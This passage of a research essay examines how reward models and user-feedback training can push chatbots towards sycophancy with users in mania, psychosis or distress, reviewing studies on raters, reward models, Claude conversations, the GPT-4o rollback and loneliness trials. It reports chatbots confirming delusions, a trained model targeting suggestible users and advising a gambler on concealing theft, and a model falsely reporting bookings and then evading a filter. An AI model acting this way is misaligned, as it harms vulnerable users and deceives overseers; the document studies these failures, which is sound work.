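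Training the chatbot can magnify this small advantage. Developers typically train it towards high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, the odds of the favoured reply over the other change by a factor of exp(reward shift / penalty strength). A shift of 0.12 raises the odds by 13% when the penalty strength is 1, and more than triples them when it is 0.1.

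The same formula shows what could happen to the excited user. Raters preferred validation by about two to one, which gave it a lead of 0.79. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of validation by more than 2,500. A chatbot that began equally likely to give either reply would validate almost every time.

Shared working conditions would also make the bias harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation does not make the average shift larger.

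Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favour replies that validate a person immediately and unconditionally and spend a long time on feelings before suggesting help. They predict that this preference will grow as raters see more distressing material. They expect chatbots trained on these ratings to show this style most strongly in conversations about trauma or loneliness and hardly at all in factual answers. Chatbots trained with different groups of raters, working under different conditions, should therefore differ most on emotional prompts. They also expect affected chatbots to offer more validation for each attempt to redirect the person towards help, and to answer borderline messages about suicide with support more often than with a stock refusal.

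This hypothesis is untested, and the values of f, δ and the correlation are illustrative. Testing the effect of exposure on raters requires records that companies keep private. The proposed pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3, an open model, on 200 prompts, but it could show only whether the measures of emotional style work. It would be evidence against the hypothesis if raters' preferences stayed stable after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions.

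*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) offers some evidence of fatigue from a different kind of rating, in which three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average number of identical labels they gave in a row grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. The trend was clear for two of the three, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. Fatigue could explain this, but the study does not show that tired people favour one kind of chatbot reply.

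The predicted bias would not harm every tail user. Unconditional validation could strengthen a delusion, but a supportive answer may serve a suicidal user better than a stock refusal.

### When training amplifies rater bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved when training increases a bias and when it reduces one. When a user's message expresses a false belief, some of the chatbot's possible replies agree with the belief and others correct it. Training increases agreement if, among the replies the starting model would write, agreement has a positive covariance with exp(reward / penalty), meaning that this quantity is higher on average for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. Under light training, this holds if agreeing replies have a higher average reward. Under heavier training, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can increase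 agreement even if agreeing replies have a lower average reward.

The effect of a biased reward model also depends on how often the starting model agrees with users. If the starting model agrees with probability p, training changes that probability in proportion to p × (1 − p), other things being equal. A biased reward model therefore has little effect on a chatbot that almost never confirms that aircraft are stealing someone's thoughts, at least under light training.

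Shapira and colleagues trace the direction of the change back to the raters. For each pair of replies, one agreeing and one correcting, they calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, then average these values across pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, a positive average means that agreeing replies get a higher average reward than correcting ones.

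This average can be negative even when most raters prefer the agreeing reply in most pairs. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are about −0.21, so light training would make agreement less common. Near-unanimous rejection of a few terrible replies can outweigh a slight preference for agreement in the rest, which gives tail users some protection if raters recognise the terrible replies.

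The researchers used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the selected replies agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

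The reward models therefore worsened sycophancy on some questions and reduced it on others. The proportions could be quite different for a delusion or a manic plan, where the error is harder to look up and correcting it may seem unkind. The researchers also derived the smallest change that would stop training from increasing agreement, which is a penalty on replies that endorse a false belief. To apply it, a developer must reliably detect such replies, which is difficult when the belief is only implied.

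### When the mismatch does no harm

Raters can be very unlike a user and still reward the right reply. A manic user who wants help converting a spreadsheet to another format needs the same answer as anyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary preference learning still ranks replies by average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to the value of every reply. Mania violates this condition because it lowers the value of encouragement much more than the value of caution.

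Rarity can also be harmless. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) covers cases where the mix of inputs changes between training and use but the relationship between input and correct answer does not. If the model can represent that relationship exactly, ordinary training is as good as any other method, up to a constant factor, and rare cases don't need extra weight. For this to apply to tail users, their messages would have to reveal the relevant state, raters would have to respond to it correctly, and the reward model would have to be flexible enough to fit common and rare messages together. Even then, the remaining error would depend on how much the model could learn about rare messages from common ones.

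A wrong score may also have little effect on what users read. The starting model may rarely write the harmful reply, or a strong penalty may keep the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. OpenAI and other developers also combine several signals when they train a chatbot, and the other signals can outweigh the raters' judgments.

The difference between rater and user may sometimes help. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that a chatbot becomes more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the replies, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. If this is right, a rater who does not share a manic user's confidence in the new business has less reason to reward a reply for endorsing it.

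## What raters and reward models prefer in replies to people in distress

If ordinary raters misjudge replies to people in distress, therapists who read the same replies should often disagree with those raters. Very little research compares the two groups, and what exists found that they mostly agreed. But the questions in that research were about problems such as depression, anxiety and relationships, which are very different from a manic or psychotic episode.

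### Lay people and therapists rating the same replies

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a website where licensed therapists answer the public's questions about mental health. They paired one therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. 150 Americans recruited online and 23 licensed therapists each read both answers to three questions. The researchers did not tell them that chatbots had written some of the answers. Participants rated statements such as "This response is clear" on a five-point scale.

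Both lay raters and therapists rated the chatbots' answers higher than therapists' answers for clarity, support, respect and overall appeal. The therapists also found the chatbots' answers more professionally acceptable. The therapists provided less evidence, because 23 people reading three questions each made only 69 comparisons, against 450 from the lay group. Many of their results would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The researchers compared chatbot and therapist answers within each group but did not compare the groups with each other, so they could have missed a modest difference between lay and professional judgement.

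They checked all the answers by hand in advance to make sure none was harmful. This protected the participants, but it also removed the answers on which a lay person and a therapist seem most likely to disagree.

About 71% of the lay group had been in therapy themselves. Those with less than a year of therapy rated ChatGPT's answers less favourably, relative to the therapists' answers, than people who had never had any. The difference was in the same direction for those with longer experience, but less clear. A rater's own history of therapy may therefore shift their ratings somewhat, even for everyday problems.

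Both groups liked the chatbot's answer more, but 76% of the lay group said they would rather take such a question to a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend a chatbot for the kind of advice a therapy session provides. Preference data would record only which answer they liked more.

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used many more professionals but no lay raters. One hundred mental health practitioners judged answers to 100 questions from the same website, with five practitioners judging each answer. They did not know who or what had written the answers. The human answer to each question was the one with the most votes on the site.

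| Source of the answer | Overall quality (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) | Flagged for medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 1.78 | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 1.36 | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 1.64 | 8% |
| Online therapists | 2.60 | 2.72 | 2.56 | 17% |

The voters chose among therapists' answers and never saw the chatbots', so the poor marks for the top-voted therapist answers don't mean that the public and the professionals disagree.

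The last column, which matters more for training, gives the share of judgements that an answer contained diagnosis or treatment guidance that only a licensed professional should offer. Llama's answers scored best overall, but practitioners flagged them for this twice as often as GPT-4's. If a developer had asked these practitioners only which answer was better, they would probably have picked Llama's most of the time, and the reward model would have learned nothing about the flags. Preference data can therefore miss a safety problem even when the raters are experts, if the task gives them no way to record it.

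The split between professionals and AI judges was clearer. Nine language models that rated the same answers on the same criteria systematically overrated the chatbots' answers and missed safety concerns that the practitioners had raised. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) describes another large comparison of experts with AI judges, again without a lay group.

None of this is evidence that ordinary raters mislabel replies. Lay people and therapists seem to like much the same answers to everyday questions when harmful answers are removed.

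### People rate agreement highly even when it affects them badly

Lay people and therapists could agree and both prefer the wrong reply. To find out whether they do, researchers have to measure how a reply affects the person who reads it.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the person who posted to be in the wrong. Each participant read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

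| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | up 62% | up 43% | up 25% |
| Willingness to make amends | down 28% | down 21% | down 10% |

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in a preprint with the same title that participants nevertheless rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher, both in the first imagined dispute and in the live chat. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Neither a warmer tone nor telling participants that a human had written the reply significantly changed the effect on their judgement of the dispute.

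In one kind of experiment, people imagined being in another person's position in a dispute, as OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT asked raters to do in borderline cases. In the other, people discussed their own quarrels, as users do. Both groups rated sycophantic replies 9% higher. If ordinary raters and ordinary users share this taste, replacing raters with users would not correct it.

This comes closer than any other evidence here to demonstrating label error, because people gave higher ratings to replies that left them less willing to repair a relationship. But each participant saw only one kind of reply, so nobody compared two, and flattery may be easier to spot next to a blunter reply. The researchers also steered the live chats towards ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts to avoid upsetting people, and some participants may actually have been in the right. The participants were members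 of the general public, so the size of the effect on someone who is already manic is unknown.

An experiment on refusals gives some reason to doubt that raters would choose better replies if they knew more about the user. The hidden-state calculations in the previous section assumed that raters would switch from encouragement to caution on learning that a writer is manic. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people a request to send to a chatbot and a motive for sending it. One participant might want classic jokes for a light-hearted coffee-table book, while another might want to rework the same jokes to offend people. The chatbot's replies ranged from a flat refusal to a full answer.

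Participants preferred the full answer whatever their motive. They knew the motive, and it should have changed which reply was best, but it had a negligible effect on their ratings. However, they were playing the user, and a person with a bad motive naturally likes getting what they asked for. An outside rater might be stricter, and might also respond differently to illness than to malice.

Among the replies that held something back, participants liked partial compliance best, meaning general information without actionable details or an open refusal. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, but the six reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested undervalued it. If the same is true of conversations about suicide, reward models would favour refusals that feel like a brush-off. That remains a guess, because the requests in this study involved offensive,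 dangerous, false or private material and were not written as crisis conversations.

### How reward models score counselling replies

Scoring replies to counselling clients is a distribution shift for a reward model trained on ordinary conversations. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) measured how well several reward models score such replies. They collected 26,483 client messages from existing datasets. For each message, four language models drawn at random from a pool of 20 each wrote a reply as a therapist.

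GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles that the researchers had developed with experts in social work and psychiatry. The principles include empathy, relevance, avoiding harmful content and helping clients explore their own thoughts. The reply with the higher average score became the preferred one, and the researchers discarded any pair whose averages differed by less than a point. They called the result PsyCoPref. Two psychotherapists judged a random sample of 200 pairs and agreed with each other on 174. One agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 184 pairs and the other on 170.

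The next table gives the share of 2,324 test pairs on which each reward model agreed with GPT-4o's label. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Trained on counselling pairs? | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | No | 57.9% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion parameters | No | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on HelpSteer2, a general dataset | No | 81.7% |
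| Nemotron Reward, 70 billion parameters | No | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on HelpSteer2 and PsyCoPref | Yes | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on PsyCoPref | Yes | 97.8% |

The smaller Skywork model did little better than chance on pairs that the researchers had selected for a clear difference in quality. It ranked near the top of a general benchmark for reward models at the time, so a high general score did not guarantee that a model could pick the better counselling reply.

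A shortage of counselling data cannot be the whole explanation. The smaller Skywork model also started from Llama 3.1 8B, and the version trained on HelpSteer2 beat it by 24 percentage points without any counselling pairs, so the choice of general data evidently matters a great deal. But adding PsyCoPref to HelpSteer2 raised agreement by another 16 points and slightly raised the model's score on the general benchmark, as one would expect if the original problem was partly coverage error.

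GPT-4o labelled both the training pairs and the test pairs. A reward model trained on its labels learns its habits as well as any sound judgement, and both raise the model's test score. The therapists matched the labels 88.5% of the time on average, while the specially trained models matched them about 98% of the time. That gap of about ten points may well reflect skill at predicting GPT-4o. Nemotron, which was not trained on counselling pairs, agreed with the labels about as often as a therapist did.

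The marking scheme also gives little weight to safety. Suppose two replies score the same on six principles, but one gets 5 for avoiding harm and the other gets 1. Their averages differ by 4/7, or 0.57, which is below the one-point threshold, so the pair is thrown out. A dangerous reply can therefore lose in PsyCoPref only if it is also worse in other ways, and a reply that warmly and fluently agrees with a delusion might not be.

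Crises are also rare in the data, where only 529 of the client messages, or 2%, concern crisis and safety. If the test pairs have the same proportion, about 46 of them concern crises. The accuracy figures in the table average over all topics, so a model could get all 46 wrong and still have high accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues then trained chatbots with these data. The best one beat GPT-4o's replies in 87% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. When both had to write replies of similar length, it won 77% of comparisons, so part of its advantage came from writing more.

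### Habits that reward models carry into new conversations

The effect of length is one example of how a reward model can learn features that tend to accompany good replies in its training data and then reward them where they are useless. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five such features: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They used a language model to rewrite replies so that one feature became much stronger and the rest stayed roughly the same. For each feature, they compared the choices of four reward models and three AI judges with the majority choice of three people on 100 pairs of replies.

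The reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, and on more than half the pairs testing vagueness and jargon, their worst features. On average, exaggerating a feature made people slightly less likely to prefer a reply, but made a strong reward model more likely to prefer it. The raters whose choices trained these models had only a mild preference for some of the features. For example, when only one of two replies used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

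The results for sycophancy fit the claim about raters less well. The reward models chose sycophantic replies about as often as people did, roughly half the time, while the AI judges chose them around 75% to 85% of the time. A developer that replaced paid raters with these judges to avoid human bias would have made this bias worse. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded. The prompts expressed opinions on subjects such as modern art, not delusions such as a belief that aircraft were stealing the user's thoughts.

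Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated reply was marked as worse. Since better-chosen examples helped, at least some of the error came from gaps in the training data, and that part is closer to coverage error than to bad judgement by raters. However, the improvement was small, and the developer has to know which habit to look for.

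### Vulnerable users in 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The studies discussed so far used forum questions, invented disputes or volunteers. The most detailed evidence on real conversations comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning a risk that a conversation will distort the user's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions. For example, a conversation may distort beliefs if the chatbot confirms a delusion, value judgements if the user lets the chatbot decide who is right or whether they are a good person, and actions if the user hands over personal decisions and sends messages the chatbot wrote. A Claude model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely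 technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest from none to severe. No researcher read users' conversations without permission. On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's grades fell within one level of a human's grade.

The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs of severe vulnerability in the user appeared in about one in 300. That figure counts conversations and covers abuse, complete isolation and other extreme distress as well as suicidal crisis, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's weekly figures for suicidal planning. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

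In some of the conversations, users sound very much like people experiencing mania or psychosis, although the grader did not diagnose anyone. In one group, users said relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were following and watching them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In another group, it affirmed users' claims to be prophets or divine beings. Claude distorted users' beliefs much more often by agreeing with what they already believed than by inventing facts. Users usually asked for this agreement and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated.

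Risky conversations were also more common when the user was more vulnerable. Vulnerable people may have asked for different things, so this does not mean that Claude treated them worse. But rewarding this kind of reply disproportionately affects the users least able to resist it.

In some conversations, the researchers found signs that the distortion had actually happened. Users adopted a false belief and acted on it in about 0.048% of conversations, for instance by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users acted in ways that did not reflect their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something do not always return to tell the chatbot.

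### Which of these conversations users liked

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. The share was higher among conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting beliefs, and the same was true for values and for actions.

After the harm had occurred, ratings were still above average where users had come to hold a false belief, but well below average where they had acted against their own values. Users who had acted against their values often knew that something had gone wrong and used the thumbs-down button to report it. Most of those with a false belief still believed what Claude had confirmed, so they had no reason to complain, and the same is true almost by definition of a person with a delusion.

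These ratings suggest that users made labeling errors, but don't prove it. Each thumb rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The data also include only people who chose to give feedback.

Timing could also account for some of the difference. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and risky conversations became more common over the same period. Risky conversations would therefore be rated above the average for the whole period even if users had been indifferent to the risk. The researchers compared the ratings with that single average rather than month by month. They found the same pattern across subject areas, so differences in topic are an unlikely explanation.

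### A reward model choosing from 32 replies

If users like these replies and developers train on what users like, the reward model might be expected to favour them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. (Anthropic calls it a preference model.)

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 invent 3,600 conversations ending in a message that invited a disempowering reply, such as a request to confirm a suspicion. They kept the 360 that most often drew such a reply from a smaller model told to validate everything. The categories included paranoia and grandiose delusions, and some of the invented users were isolated or in a mental health crisis. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not told to validate everything, then wrote 32 replies to each of the 360 prompts, and Opus 4.5 judged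 whether each reply was disempowering.

The experiment used best-of-N sampling, the method Shapira and colleagues used, which keeps only the highest-scoring of N replies. The larger N is, the more strongly the selected reply reflects the reward model's preferences. Researchers can use this to see where training against a reward model would push a chatbot, without doing the training. Suppose half of the replies to some prompt are disempowering. With 32 replies to choose from, a reward model that always scored disempowering replies below the others would almost never select one, while a reward model whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would select one half the time.

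Anthropic's reward model behaved much like the indifferent one. When it chose from more replies, the rate of disempowering replies did not change much. Training a chatbot with it would probably neither create the problem nor remove it. A chatbot that sometimes confirms that a neighbour is spying on someone would probably still do so after training.

In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, the average hid the fact that reward models favoured agreement on some prompts and correction on others. The same could be true here. A reward model that strongly favoured replies rejecting delusions, but also favoured replies giving orders about laundry, could produce a flat line when the results are averaged.

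The researchers also found that the grader had given some replies different grades for no apparent reason. Random mistakes like these make a reward model's preferences look weaker than they are. If the grader were wrong one time in five, a real fall from 50% to 30% would look like a fall from 50% to 38%. In other cases, two replies gave identical advice, and the grader graded them differently only because one added a phrase like "but you know best". The researchers therefore warn that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured.

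It is unclear from their published examples whether the replies graded as disempowering were worse. In one, a user has deadlines and laundry to deal with, has not eaten by one in the afternoon, and asks the chatbot to decide what to do because they can't think straight. Both replies tell them to eat, but one gives a short series of orders and the other hands the decision back at the end. The reward model gave the first 0.838 and the second −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose the orders about 73% of the time. They might be right to, since this user could not cope with being asked to decide.

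Sharma and colleagues say that immediate safety should come before empowerment when a user is in acute crisis. Directly telling a suicidal person to call someone may be the best reply, but the study's grader could count it as disempowering. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about label error for that group. It is better evidence about delusions, because a reply that endorses a delusion is hard to defend, but the published result combines all the categories.

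### No public test for mania or psychosis

No developer appears to have published a test of whether the reward models it uses in training agree with clinicians' labels on pairs of replies to users in mania or psychosis. No one seems to have independently tested open reward models this way either. Anthropic's experiment is the closest in subject matter, but a Claude model wrote the conversations and graded the replies. PsyCoPref draws more on expert judgement, since therapists checked a sample of its labels, but few of its conversations involve a crisis.

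Researchers have put more work into testing the finished chatbots. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), for example, uses an AI judge to score chatbots' replies against a marking scheme that experts wrote for several kinds of mental health crisis. The scheme also penalises replies that assume a crisis where there is none. Such a test can identify a bad reply, but it cannot show whether the reward model favoured it.

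## What happens when users in distress give the feedback themselves

If paid raters are too unlike a chatbot's users, the developer could ask the users to rate replies instead. Users already press thumbs and emoji buttons in large numbers, and collecting this feedback costs the developer almost nothing. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta argue for this approach in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They argue that paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, while real users have their own goals and values. A user also knows things that a rater can't see, such as whether there is a newborn in the house.

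But a user who is manic may know that they have slept three hours a night and still prefer the congratulation. In the earlier example, informed raters chose validation for only 5% of manic writers. Suppose users choose for themselves, and manic users pick validation 95% of the time while the others choose as the raters did. The 95% is invented, but it is plausible that manic users would choose validation more often than raters chose it for them. When the message gives no clue to the writer's state, validation's lead rises only slightly, from 0.79 points to 0.87, because manic users cast just 2% of the votes.

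The change is much larger when the message contains a clue to mania. Manic writers sent 38% of the messages that mentioned hardly sleeping. On those messages, informed raters favor the cautious reply by 0.19, while the users' own votes favor validation by about 1.35. If the text made mania certain, caution's lead of 2.94 would become an equal lead for validation. User feedback could do the most damage in the conversations where a chatbot had enough information to be careful.

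### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model it had put into ChatGPT in May 2024, and added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its training. The company had found these clicks useful before, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also included other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data.

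Before release, the new model generally did well on fixed sets of test prompts, including those for behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

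OpenAI began releasing the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it saw that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the withdrawn model had flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

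The A/B test was badly suited to catching this. It measured thumbs, side-by-side choices and how much people used the model, so it was likely to miss the same problems as the new training signal. It also relied on averages. At the rate OpenAI later estimated, a test with 100,000 users would include about 70 with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The update could have harmed all of them without noticeably changing the average.

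It is less clear how much of the problem the thumbs signal caused. OpenAI offered only an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, may together have tipped the model into sycophancy. The company believed that these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, quoted by 9to5Mac, the company said more bluntly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account includes a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the new thumbs signal, which would settle the matter.

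Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that the thumbs signal was too easy to exploit, because a model trained on several rewards improves fastest on the simplest one. Lambert is an outsider, but his reading is reasonable. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Shapira and colleagues made much the same untested conjecture.

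The timing is also a problem, because the signal OpenAI added in April cannot explain conversations from March 2025. That month, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them, according to *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times report syndicated in The Star.

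### An experiment with simulated thumbs

The year before, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had run a controlled version of this kind of training, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. In most of the experiments, another copy of the same model played the user and scored each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups, collected new conversations with it, and repeated this until the scores stopped rising.

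In a setting called therapy-talk, simulated users described one of 12 problems, such as drinking, gambling, overspending or violence, and a strong wish to give in to it. When all the users rewarded encouragement to give in, the chatbot learned to provide it within a few rounds. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a gambling addiction who was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing.

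Williams and colleagues then made the population more realistic, so that most users rewarded sound advice and only 2% rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to give harmful replies to that 2% and appropriate ones to nearly everyone else. It could tell them apart because each conversation came with notes about the user, which described the 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

The chatbot also learned to identify suggestible users from less obvious cues. In follow-up experiments, half the users were suggestible. When the only difference in the notes was that these users preferred red to blue, the chatbot learned to use that. When their opening messages were identical to other users', it used differences later in the conversation, though less accurately. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with suggestible users and 20% with the rest.

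The researchers first tried to fix the problem by adding standard safety data to each round of training. Even when this made up three quarters of the data, it did little to reduce harmful replies in therapy-talk, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. When only 2% of users were suggestible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on these tests, even without the added safety data.

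The other fix was to have an AI judge remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline replies that the judge let through. In a separate setting, the chatbot was supposed to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and it had learned to tell users that the booking had worked. Filtering stopped most of the lying, but the chatbot began talking people out of the trip instead, which was harder for the judge to detect as a problem.

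### How much simulated users can show

One objection is that no people took part, and a language model told to play a gullible patient may reward bad advice far more consistently than any real patient would. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up were unrealistic, including the tool that always failed, but they argue that their result requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies. The thumbs-up ratings of risky Claude conversations suggest that this minority exists.

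The strength of the effect is harder to defend. Because the researchers trained only on the extremes, 2% of users could supply up to about a third of the positive examples. Real feedback may be less lopsided. OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. If the users who send them reacted ten times as often as everyone else, they would still provide only about 0.3% of all reactions. The experiment shows that training can single out a vulnerable minority, but it probably exaggerates how easily this happens. But the effect showed little sign of fading as the researchers made the minority smaller, and a large company has far more data from which a model could learn to single out such users.

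One advantage of paid raters is that a chatbot in training usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. It can therefore learn only what works on raters in general, not how to treat gullible raters differently from sceptical ones. When users give the feedback, the person whose weaknesses appear in the conversation also rates the reply, so the chatbot can learn to tailor its replies to those weaknesses.

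Han and colleagues provide the best public evidence from real users. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict when a user of Meta's chatbot would add a heart emoji to a reply. Users did this for about 0.1% of messages, most often in personal writing, recommendations and what the researchers call "AI bonding". They then trained versions of a Llama 3 model on this reward and on rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying how much the heart reward counted, and tested each version on at least a million live prompts. Giving the heart reward a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

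Both versions scored lower than the baseline on helpfulness and safety. Their tone became noticeably bubblier, and putting too much weight on hearts made replies end repetitively with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The heart-trained reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

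They took activity in a new user's second week as a sign of satisfaction, and chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active that week. But an isolated person may equally come back out of emotional reliance. The published results do not separate vulnerable users from the rest, so they cannot show whether anything like the targeting in the simulation occurred.

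### Loneliness after weeks of use

Isolation is a particularly difficult case because a warm reply can help in the short term and contribute to harm over months. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, about as much as talking to a human stranger and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had briefly met first. A lonely user who presses thumbs-up after a conversation may be accurately reporting that they feel better.

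Several randomised trials measured how people were doing weeks later. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, had people use ChatGPT every day by text or voice. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) altered a model's internal activity to make the model more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and inclined to build a bond. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed people's views with a neutral one. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) gave each person only one conversation, about either a personal problem or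 a hobby. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI.

| Trial | People | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least 5 minutes a day for 4 weeks | Slightly less lonely, but socialised slightly less; no group without a chatbot |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 5–10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking made no difference to emotional or social health |
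| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 12 conversations over 3 weeks | Sycophancy lowered satisfaction with social life, 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One 20-minute conversation | Personal advice no better than hobby chat after 2–3 weeks |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 14 days without AI, or 1 day | The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more |

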